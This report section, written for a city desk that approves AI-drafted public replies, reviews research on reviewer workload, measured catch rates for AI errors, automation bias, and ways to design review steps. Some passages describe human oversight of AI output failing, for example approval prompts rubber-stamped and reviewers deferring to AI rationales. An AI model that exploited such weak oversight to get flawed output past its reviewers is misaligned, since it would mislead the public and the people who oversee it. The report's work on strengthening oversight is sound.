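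Handling times from medicine don't apply directly to the city desk. A doctor can ignore a draft and write her own reply, while a reviewer in an approval queue must decide on every draft. Most city replies also have a standard answer that two reviewers would agree on, so they should need less rewriting. The desk should time its own checks for a few weeks, separately for each risk class, and assume four minutes per check only until it has the results.

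### How load affects accuracy

A heavy load can make reviewers less accurate, either because they are tired or because a long queue makes each careful check seem to take too much time. These causes need different remedies, since a break may help a tired reviewer but doesn't shorten the queue.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that accounts for fatigue when it divides work between an AI model and a human expert. As the expert reviews more images, her accuracy rises briefly while she warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example curve, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The system learned to send the expert difficult images while she was fresh, and it was more accurate than four methods that ignore fatigue.

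The researchers simulated the expert, basing the curves on earlier psychology and drawing her errors at random, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly real reviewers tire. The simulated expert recovers only between sessions, so the results contain no evidence about breaks within a session. The method's solution is having the AI make the decisions when the human is tired, which at the city desk would mean publishing unread drafts. The desk can still borrow the order of work by giving reviewers difficult but non-urgent drafts at the start of a session.

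The evidence from real people concerns vigilance, the ability to keep noticing something over a long period. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that vigilance declines during prolonged or repetitive tasks. They also mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was 50. The case illustrates the danger, but a single case can't show that the load caused the error.

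The city desk's work resembles a vigilance task because flawed drafts are rare. Each of the three reviewers sees about 80 drafts a day, of which four are flawed, so she may read for two hours before reaching one. But she reads at her own pace and also edits text, which may keep her more alert than someone watching a screen for a rare signal. Her alertness probably still declines over a shift, but we don't know by how much, so a limit copied from radiology would be no better than a guess.

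Bartolucci and Vivo explain the effect of a long queue without assuming that reviewers get tired. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of an error will check fewer drafts and spend less time on each as the queue grows. In their illustration, as risky drafts become more common, the chance of error needed to justify a check rises from 11% to 33%. The result is theoretical, but a storm does bring the city more drafts and harder ones at the same time, which gives reviewers the strongest reason to skip checks.

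### Limits for the city desk

No source in this report establishes a safe number of drafts per hour, so the desk has to start from its own handling times. It should limit review minutes rather than the number of drafts, because ten safety warnings take much more work than ten concert listings. If a reviewer is available 85% of the time and the desk aims for 80% utilisation of that time, she should spend about 41 minutes of each hour reviewing. That is enough for four high-risk drafts, ten medium-risk ones or 16 low-risk ones. For the usual mix, three reviewers can take about 30 drafts an hour. This is the desk's current volume, so it has no room for growth without more staff or fewer drafts.

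*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar cap on the total hours an institution's reviewers work in each review period. The cap should apply to actual review time. If the desk assigned drafts up to the limit based on estimated times and required reviewers to finish them all, low estimates would push reviewers past the limit. With a cap on actual time, reviewers stop when they reach it and the remaining drafts wait. This protects the quality of each check but lengthens the queue, so the cap works only if the desk has decided beforehand what happens to late drafts.

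Staffing calculations also have to allow for breaks and rotation. If all three reviewers take a 15-minute break together, seven or eight drafts accumulate and take about half an hour to clear. If they take breaks one at a time, the other two can just keep up with the 30 drafts that arrive each hour. Reviewers could also rotate, each spending one hour in four on other work, such as correcting the web pages that produced bad drafts. With only three people, this would reduce the desk's capacity to about 29 drafts an hour, which is below the arrival rate. Rotation therefore requires a fourth reviewer, so that three are always reviewing. Each would then see about 60 drafts a day instead of 80. The studies above don't test this schedule, so the desk should compare catch rates early and late in a session and shorten the sessions if reviewers miss more towards the end.

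The desk can also control how much enters the queue. In systems that send only some items to a person, the arrival rate multiplied by the share sent for review must stay below the reviewers' capacity (*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*, 2026). If 60 drafts an hour arrived and the team could decide 38, it could review just under 64% of them, or about half if it wanted to keep waits short. The paper's system automatically lowers the share when reviewers are busy. Like the BACID rule, this approach is unsuitable for drafts that require approval.

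A better way to reduce the load is to stop producing drafts that nobody needs. Four in five of the New York system's drafts were for messages that nobody answered. Suppose the city desk receives 40 drafts an hour, and eight of them answer comments such as "Thanks!" that need no response. With reviewers available 85% of the time, the backlog grows all day. Without the unnecessary drafts, 32 arrive an hour and the average wait settles at about 7 minutes.

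Hospitals have tried selective drafting too. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* describes a project at the University of California San Diego in which the AI system drafted replies only to messages about refills, results and paperwork, and to general questions. If a draft wasn't ready within four minutes, the physician received the message without one. A city could start with subjects where reviewers approve most drafts with few changes. It could also have someone regularly read a sample of the messages that got no draft, because some of them, such as "Thanks, but is it open on Monday?", still need an answer.

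## What reviewers catch and what they miss

The city desk's calculations have so far used an invented figure of 75% for the share of flawed drafts that reviewers catch. Most of the catch rates that researchers have measured are lower. The measured rates range from about 14% to about 90%, depending on who was checking what, so a desk can't pick one and apply it to its own queue. It needs to know why some reviewers caught so many more flaws than others.

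### Doctors checking AI replies to patients

The experiment that most resembles an approval queue comes from primary care. Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) gave 20 doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, the average doctor missed two thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four.

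Some of the errors were dangerous. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelled drug name, outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

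Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in it. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the facts. This also limits what can be concluded from the live hospital pilots in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, where researchers often measured how much text the clinicians changed, because a heavily edited reply can still contain a dangerous sentence.

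The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 20 doctors and four errors. It was also a simulation, and doctors may read more carefully when a real patient will act on the reply. But more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, compared with 5% at the city desk, so the doctors had more reason to be suspicious than the desk's reviewers do. If the desk's reviewers also caught only a third of errors, the desk would publish eight of its twelve flawed drafts each day instead of three, and reviewers would spend 240 minutes for each error they stopped instead of 107.

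### Which errors people find

A much larger experiment shows how strongly the catch rate depends on the kind of error. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 paid participants through the research website Prolific. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value supposedly extracted by an AI system, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They used the first three tables to create a good or bad impression of the AI and scored only the other seven, four of which had a wrong value.

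Participants caught 82% of slips in the value, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the number came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors they had to find by applying a rule about which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants correctly judged one value that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction in emissions accounting.

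Overall, participants judged about two thirds of the values correctly. Someone who called every value wrong would have scored 57%.

The city desk has errors of all these kinds. A wrong digit in a telephone number resembles the slips, while catching the error in the recycling reply required the reviewer to know and apply a condition. Suppose the desk's twelve flawed drafts included four slips, four values from the wrong row of a table and four failures to apply a rule. At the experiment's rates, reviewers would catch between seven and eight of them, or 63%. If ten of the twelve were failures to apply a rule, reviewers would catch fewer than five, or 39%. They would seem much less reliable, even if they worked just as hard, because the mix of errors had changed.

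#### What changed people's accuracy

Beck and colleagues randomly chose half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. Those who had to type flagged fewer values, so they accepted more wrong ones but also challenged fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that included participants' characteristics. In an approval queue, missing an error is worse than challenging a correct value, because a wrong notice reaches the public and a needless challenge only takes a few minutes. The extra step could therefore do harm even if it left average accuracy unchanged.

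Attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall than sceptics, though sceptics also challenged more correct values. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. It is still a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign opinions of AI, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them find errors.

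Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference to how well participants caught errors, but this was a weak test of incentives because the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10%. Participants who began with three wrong values were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three correct ones. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, although in the statistical model those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors.

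The later version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review* reports the same main results. The participants were paid volunteers who checked single numbers, more than half of which were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which errors are hard to catch than of how many a trained editor would miss in a notice.

### Approval prompts in a coding tool

Reviewers in an approval queue make the same decision dozens of times a day. The largest body of data on that kind of repetition comes from software. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, lets an AI agent write and run code, and can ask the user to approve individual actions first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

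That percentage alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the actions were probably safe. When few drafts are flawed, the approval rate also depends little on how many flaws reviewers catch. At the city desk, where 5% of drafts are flawed, reviewers who approved every sound draft would have an approval rate of about 96% if they caught 75% of the flawed ones, and about 99% if they caught only 25%.

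Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for a whole piece of work, a higher rate than for individual actions. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people approve individual actions out of habit. Users may also want changes to a plan more often because it involves choices about what to build as well as questions of safety.

Anthropic's trial is more informative because it measured a catch rate. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of a single prompt with a clearly dangerous request. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the request. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

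The drop fits with repetition wearing down attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous request. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who had already been through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check in its own product, so it had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

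Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or turned them off for a certain type of command. The city desk's reviewers can't switch off the queue, but approving drafts without reading them would have nearly the same effect.

A 13.6% catch rate is probably too low an estimate for the desk, because checking drafts is the reviewers' main job, whereas programmers see an approval prompt as an interruption to other work. The fall in the catch rate over a session is more worrying, because each reviewer decides on about 80 drafts a day.

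### When the AI gives its reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reviewers check better when an AI system explains its answer, since an explanation gives them something to test. In this field experiment, led from Harvard Business School, 228 people screened 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The screeners were 72 experts connected with the programme and 156 students or recent graduates. Each decided whether an entry should go on to the next round, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes.

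For some entries the screeners had no AI recommendation. For others they saw a "pass" or "fail" from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, either alone or with a written rationale. Each person worked under two of the three conditions. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's:

| | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
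| Entries GPT-4 would fail | 38% | About 60% | 65% |

When screeners did not see GPT-4's recommendation, they agreed with it about rejecting an entry in 38% of cases. Seeing the recommendation had the largest effect, raising agreement by more than 20 percentage points. The rationale mattered mainly for questions of judgement, such as whether an entry was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. On these questions, it made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4. It made no significant difference on factual questions, such as whether a prototype existed. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

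Agreeing with an AI system is a mistake only if the system is wrong. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on 3,002 decisions from the experiment, reports that screeners did better with either form of AI help than without it. But the rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI's recommendations without further improving their decisions, and may have led them to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. The experiment had no answer key like the one Beck and colleagues used, so it is stronger evidence about deference than about errors.

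A rationale can persuade people without informing them. GPT-4 produced both its verdicts and its reasons by generating likely text, so a fluent rationale could accompany a bad verdict as easily as a good one. At the city desk, a second model might attach the note "The hours match the city's web page" to the recycling reply. Although true, the note would make the reviewer more likely to approve a wrong reply.

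When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around more in the entry were more likely to overrule the recommendation. Looking more closely may have led them to disagree, or they may have looked more closely because they already disagreed.

### People who make good work worse

Reviewers can also spoil a sound draft. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers carried out professional tasks, either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals in the same fields graded the results out of 7. On the writing and analysis tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, regardless of how strong their model was.

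Merali also had the models do the same tasks alone. The weaker ones scored about 3.3 to 3.7, so people improved on their work. The strongest scored about 5 to 6, higher than people did when using them, and Merali concludes that people made these models' output worse.

The design does not fully support that conclusion, at least for review. Participants had a chatbot to help them with a task, rather than a finished draft to approve. Many may have asked the model about only part of the task and never seen the answer it would have given to the whole. Some of the gap could therefore come from using the model too little rather than from editing its work badly. A reviewer who receives a strong draft can approve it as it is. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a text will be at least as good after a person has worked on it. The sceptics in *Bias in the Loop* who challenged correct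 values are another.

### Speech-recognition notes, where review worked

The strongest evidence for human review comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 medical notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

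| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The reduction from 63.6% to 7.8% took two rounds of review. The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then reduced the remainder by 49%. These are net figures, since an editor can add an error while removing others, but they are far better than the results of the doctors who checked AI replies to patients.

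The transcriptionists had several advantages. They edited for a living, and they could check the text against the recording, which contained everything the note was supposed to say. The errors were also hard to miss. The average note had 38 errors of all kinds, and many were nonsense, such as a patient who was "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. One error that remained in a signed note was "grown mass" for "groin mass", which is much closer to ordinary medical language.

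The doctors had dictated the notes themselves, so, like the reporters at Bergens Tidende, they already knew what the text should say. But half of them took more than 23 hours to sign after the text came back, by which time they may have forgotten details. Some apparently signed without reading it, because 16 signed notes still contained the visible blanks transcriptionists had left where they couldn't understand the recording. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

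Even people whose only task is to look for errors miss some. When two annotators independently searched the same 33 notes, they found 329 errors between them, but only 171 of those were found by both. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor.

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does for this kind of text, but the notes were written before language models were used for such work, and a modern AI draft rarely contains the kind of nonsense that made the transcriptionists' errors easy to spot.

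### Why flawed drafts get through

#### Trust and habit

Automation bias can begin when people sensibly try to save effort. Beck and colleagues borrow an explanation from survey research, where one person checks answers that someone else has already coded. Checkers take shortcuts to reduce mental work. They are more willing to accept suggestions from a source they like, and they expect suggestions to follow some logic, so arbitrary mistakes surprise them.

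It isn't clear how quickly people come to trust a system. Three correct values at the start had no effect on Beck and colleagues' participants. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because all the doctors saw the same share of flawed drafts.

#### Rare errors

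If 95% of drafts are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. She also hears about few of the errors in the other 5%. The measured catch rates are broadly lower where flaws were rarer:

| Who checked what | How common flaws were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists: speech-recognition notes | 64% of notes | 91% |
| Paid participants: emissions values | 57% of scored values | 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
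| Doctors: AI replies to patients | 22% of drafts | 33% |
| Doctors: notes already edited by a transcriptionist | 15% of notes | 49% |
| Paid testers: approval prompts | One prompt in a session | 14% |

For the medical notes, the table includes only clinically significant errors and gives the net reduction. The comparison can't show that rarity caused the lower rates, since the people, tasks and errors also differed. But it suggests that the city desk, where one draft in twenty is flawed, should not expect the transcriptionists' results.

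#### Fluent text

Readers often take good writing as a sign of careful work, but language models write well whether or not their facts are right. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI-written clinical notes tended to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy.

The evidence closest to public writing comes from *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers edited scientific abstracts, some written by AI and some by people, for an imaginary conference. When the researchers didn't know which were which, they made fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts, often because they found them more readable. When they knew the source, they edited both kinds by similar amounts, mainly because they changed the human-written abstracts less.

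Hazra and colleagues counted edits but didn't measure missed errors. Their experiment therefore supports the concern that readable AI text attracts fewer changes, but it doesn't show that the editors overlooked mistakes. The AI-written abstracts may have needed less work, and a separate group of expert reviewers was about as willing to accept them as the human-written ones.

#### Anchoring on the draft

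Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and moving too little away from it. In the case of the child with ketoacidosis, a doctor who read only the parent's message would have to ask what was wrong with the child, but one who also saw a draft about stomach viruses could slip into asking whether it was a good reply about stomach viruses. Anchoring also affected the MIT Solve screeners, many of whom rejected entries they would probably have passed if they had not seen GPT-4's verdict. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people anchored more strongly on AI suggestions when they had less time, so a growing backlog could make the problem worse.

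Anchoring also weakens a second opinion, because the same draft can pull both reviewers in the same direction.

#### Omissions

Omissions are harder to catch than false sentences because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to question them. She can notice one only if she already knows what should be there. The recycling reply, for example, left out the holiday closure.

Omissions made up most of the errors in the AI-written clinical notes that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed. The reported rates were 3.45% of consultation sentences left out and 1.47% of note sentences invented. About 44% of the invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. In a direct comparison, AI systems left out less than clinicians did, so reviewers face the same problem with human authors.

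Reviewers can also miss visible errors. At least 13 of Biro and colleagues' 20 doctors missed the misspelled drug name, although participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 82% of simple slips. Those participants had to compare one number with one table, while the doctors were reading a whole reply to decide whether it made sense, and people reading for meaning easily pass over a wrong letter.

### Where real checking is most likely

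Only two of the conditions that seem to help or hinder reviewers have been tested in randomised comparisons. People flag fewer errors when flagging takes more work than accepting, and on questions of judgement they defer more to an AI system that gives reasons. The evidence for the other conditions is less certain because it comes from comparing studies that differ in many ways. Reviewers seem to do best when they can compare the draft with a complete source, when they have a specific question to answer, when errors are common or obvious, and when checking is their main job. The transcriptionists had nearly all of these advantages, while the programmers who were approving one action after another had almost none.

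By these standards, the city desk's reviewers can easily catch a wrong telephone number but will struggle to notice a missing exception to a benefits rule, because the draft will probably read well, the source may be incomplete and such errors are rare. The high-risk class contains many drafts of that kind.

None of these catch rates comes from news articles, notices or replies written for the public. The doctors' replies were for individual patients, and the study of abstracts, the closest to public text, counted edits rather than errors caught. The Norwegian newsrooms could estimate how often someone rejects or fixes an AI suggestion, but not how many flawed ones get through. Editors may do better than these results suggest because they are trained to check text, or worse because many of their sources are incomplete.

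Until the city desk measures its own catch rate, it should plan for anything between one third and three quarters. Its 90% target for high-risk drafts is above that range. Only the transcriptionists reached that level, and they had a recording of everything the finished text was meant to contain.

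## Designing the review task so that drafts get checked

Telling reviewers to be careful probably won't get the city desk close to a 90% catch rate. But the desk can change who reviews a draft, what reviewers see, what they must do before approving it and how much trouble a rejection causes them. Most of these measures have a plausible mechanism but rather thin evidence behind them, so the desk should give heavy weight to how much reviewer time each one takes.

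### Who reviews

A reviewer who knows the subject is more likely to notice what a draft leaves out, but can still be misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

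The city desk should therefore send benefits drafts to someone who has worked with benefits, but it shouldn't assume that her experience will be enough. This mostly adds waiting time, since drafts that only one person may approve can't go to whoever is free. She also needs to maintain her knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people who oversee AI systems regularly do the underlying work without AI. For a reviewer, that could mean answering one resident a day from scratch, which would take perhaps ten minutes.

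The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a draft. For high-risk AI systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes this as the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Most city notices fall outside that category, but the wording is a good test for any review desk. If the mayor's office wants an announcement out by noon and the reviewer finds a wrong figure in it, she should be able to stop it without asking the mayor's office. Anyone who overrules her should have to sign the approval themselves.

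Mitchell and colleagues also argue that a reviewer should not benefit from approving the output she checks. Their position paper presents no new data, but the incentive to approve is easy to see. A manager whose project depends on the AI system looking good should not approve its drafts, and neither should a reviewer who earns a bonus for volume.

This advice can conflict with the need for expertise. The roads department knows most about a road closure, but it may prefer a notice that plays down the delays. The desk can ask the department to confirm the facts and have a desk reviewer decide whether to publish. If departments spent two minutes on each of the day's 24 high-risk drafts, the checks would take 48 minutes of their staff's time, and the desk would have to wait for the answers.

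### What the reviewer sees

#### Each claim beside its source

The screen should show every factual claim next to the passage that supports it, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which an AI system's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Showing the relevant row of a fee schedule, with its heading, makes checking easier in this way, but a link to the whole twelve-page schedule probably doesn't.

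If this measure shortened the average check by 30 seconds, it would save the desk 120 minutes a day. But it would also make missing sources harder to notice, because a screen that shows only the sources the AI system used looks complete without them. The recycling reply, for example, would match the ordinary opening hours shown beside it. The panel should therefore list every source that this type of draft requires and mark any that the system failed to retrieve, such as "Closure notices: not retrieved". It should also show the whole paragraph around each supporting passage, because exceptions often appear in the next sentence.

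When a draft revises something that a reviewer has already approved, the screen should mark the changes so that she can check a new date, for example, in seconds. Reviewers should still read a short notice in full, even if only one word has changed, because a change in one sentence can make another false. If a pool's closing date moves from Sunday to Friday, an unmarked line inviting families to Saturday's swimming class is now wrong.

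#### Reasons and rationales

The review screen should show the reason for an escalation at the top but hide the AI system's rationale for its draft, at least until the reviewer has formed a view. In the MIT Solve experiment, such rationales made people more likely to follow the AI on questions of judgement but did not improve their decisions.

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an opinion piece about AI in student services, seems to give the opposite advice. It warns that staff can't review a recommendation properly if they can't see why the system made it. The desk can follow both pieces of advice if it separates evidence from argument. "The system used the centre's web page, last updated in March" gives the reviewer something to check, while "The reply is accurate and helpful" only encourages her to agree.

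#### Marking doubtful passages

Software can also point reviewers to the parts of a draft most likely to be wrong. The closest trial tested warnings about whole cases rather than parts of them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six case descriptions with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models and shown with a traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning.

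That is encouraging, since the doctors faced serious errors in realistic text. But they received both aids at once, so the trial can't separate their effects, and a higher reasoning score doesn't necessarily mean they caught more errors. Wording may also matter. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing.

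Showing reviewers a green light for highly rated drafts could do harm at the city desk. Three models given the same incomplete web page would probably all rate the recycling reply highly, and the reviewer would have less reason to check further. The desk could show only warnings. It could also use a fixed rule to highlight every name, date, amount and telephone number, because an error in any of these can do harm even when the draft is rated highly.

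### What the reviewer must do before approving

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can see or accept AI advice, for instance by having them answer a question or record their own view. These steps interrupt the habit of clicking "approve". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which the steps that reduced overreliance most were often those that users found frustrating or cumbersome.

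#### Specific questions

Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment is unusually close to the city desk's work. They asked 214 people to review AI drafts for five writing tasks, including a library notice, a news brief and a tidied version of city council minutes. Each draft came with the AI system's plan for writing it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

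After giving a first opinion of the draft, some participants had to say what the AI system had assumed in one step of its plan. Others had to say what would happen if its most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers recorded whether it identified the planted error.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who answered the what-if question, but they did not do significantly better than the control group. In a model that accounted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the control group. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but their results don't show that asking it is better than asking nothing.

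The control group may have been hard to beat because it also had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for good comments. Most approval queues ask for much less. Participants reported about the same mental effort in every group, so the questions did not seem burdensome. They also rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it produced worse results. A desk that chose questions based on reviewers' preferences could therefore easily pick the less effective one.

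Other results are just as mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes forcing as more reliable than explanations in simple one-off decisions, but reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Selecting reviewers by personality test would still be a mistake, because people who scored higher for open-minded thinking gave less accurate feedback in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

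Questions about the particular draft seem more promising than general ones, although these experiments don't test that directly. For example, "Does an exception apply on this date or to this person?" directs the reviewer to the kind of error that people in *Bias in the Loop* usually missed, while she could tick "I have checked the facts" without reading anything. If the answer is nearly always "no", she will start giving it out of habit, so the form should also ask which source she used. At 15 seconds a draft, answering the question for all 240 drafts would take an hour a day.

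#### Confirming names and figures

For a name, date or amount, the reviewer can type what the source says into an empty box, and the software can compare her entry with the draft. She can't fill in the box just by glancing at a plausible figure. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* flagged fewer errors when flagging required typing. But here the reviewer types the entry whether she approves or rejects the draft, so the typing shouldn't push her towards approval.

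*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, an experiment on hiring, found that how intensely people verified an AI system's suggestions affected the quality of their decisions. This supports asking reviewers for real checks, but it doesn't show that typing figures is the best way to check. Typing takes about ten seconds per figure, so the desk should require it only for figures that residents will act on. Typing a figure also can't catch an error in the source itself.

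#### Answering before seeing the draft

The most demanding step is to have the reviewer answer the resident's question from the sources before she sees the draft. If she writes "closed on Monday" and then reads "open" in the draft, she has to resolve the conflict. This could reduce anchoring, because she forms her first answer without the draft's influence.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested whether people do better when they answer before consulting AI, using 130 people and two well-known brain teasers. People without AI got 33% right on average. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those invited to answer first and consult it afterwards got 67%.

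In this experiment ChatGPT was always right, so we can learn little from the result about catching its mistakes. People who answered first opened about twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT prompts as those who had ChatGPT from the start. Their first, unaided answers were right only 38% of the time, so most of the gain came after they had seen the correct advice. Answering first apparently made people more interested in the advice, which would help only if the advice was right or they could tell when it was wrong.

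The step is easier to justify when the answer is short and the reviewer can find it in a source. It works well for a question like "Is the centre open on Monday?" but not for a 400-word notice about a new parking scheme, because she would have to write most of the notice herself. For the notice, she could instead list the four or five facts that residents need and then check whether any are missing from the draft.

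### A second reviewer

A second review helps only if the second reviewer can find errors that the first missed. When two annotators separately searched the dictated medical notes described earlier, the second added about a third to the number of errors found. These annotators were looking for every error, most of them minor, and had a recording to compare with the text, so the gain for reviewers of public content could be quite different.

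A second reviewer adds less when some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose six of the desk's twelve daily errors are visible slips that each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and six are omissions that each catches 20% of the time. One reviewer catches half of the total on average. Two reviewers working independently catch 5.8 slips and 2.2 omissions on average, or about 66% of the total, compared with 75% if each reviewer had a 50% chance of catching any given error.

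The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because she would tend to check less carefully if she knew the draft had been approved. She should also use a different method. If the first reviewer compares the draft with the listed sources, the second could start from the resident's question, find the answer and only then open the draft.

A full second check takes a lot of reviewer time. The table shows how several measures would affect the desk's workload if its three reviewers are available 85% of the time, for a total of 1,224 minutes a day. The times per draft are assumptions, which the desk can replace with its own.

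| Change to the review task | Drafts affected a day | Change per draft | Change a day | Utilisation with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | – | 78% |
| Claims shown beside sources | 240 | −30 seconds | −120 minutes | 69% |
| Question about exceptions | 240 | +15 seconds | +60 minutes | 83% |
| Answer before seeing the draft: high-risk and some escalated drafts | 36 | +2 minutes | +72 minutes | 84% |
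| Second check: the six riskiest drafts | 6 | +10 minutes | +60 minutes | 83% |
| Second check: all high-risk drafts | 24 | +10 minutes | +240 minutes | 98% |

Showing claims beside their sources would offset most of the time that the other two steps add to single reviews. The three together would bring utilisation to 79%, just below the desk's 80% limit. Adding second checks for even the six riskiest drafts would raise it to 84%, so the desk would first need more reviewer time or fewer drafts.

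### What a rejection costs the reviewer

Approving a draft often takes one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason, a new draft and an awkward conversation. According to the University of Kent piece, such a system encourages approval whatever its policy. Suppose approving a draft takes four minutes and correcting one takes ten. If the desk judges a reviewer by how many drafts she finishes, each correction reduces her total by one and a half drafts compared with spending the same time on approvals.

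The desk can reduce this difference in three ways. A reviewer should be able to reject a draft by choosing a reason from a short list, and a written comment should be optional. If she is busy, someone else should write the new version, or the AI system should write it using her reason. The supervisor should judge her by the quality of her decisions and the minutes she spent reviewing, so that a long correction doesn't look like slow work.

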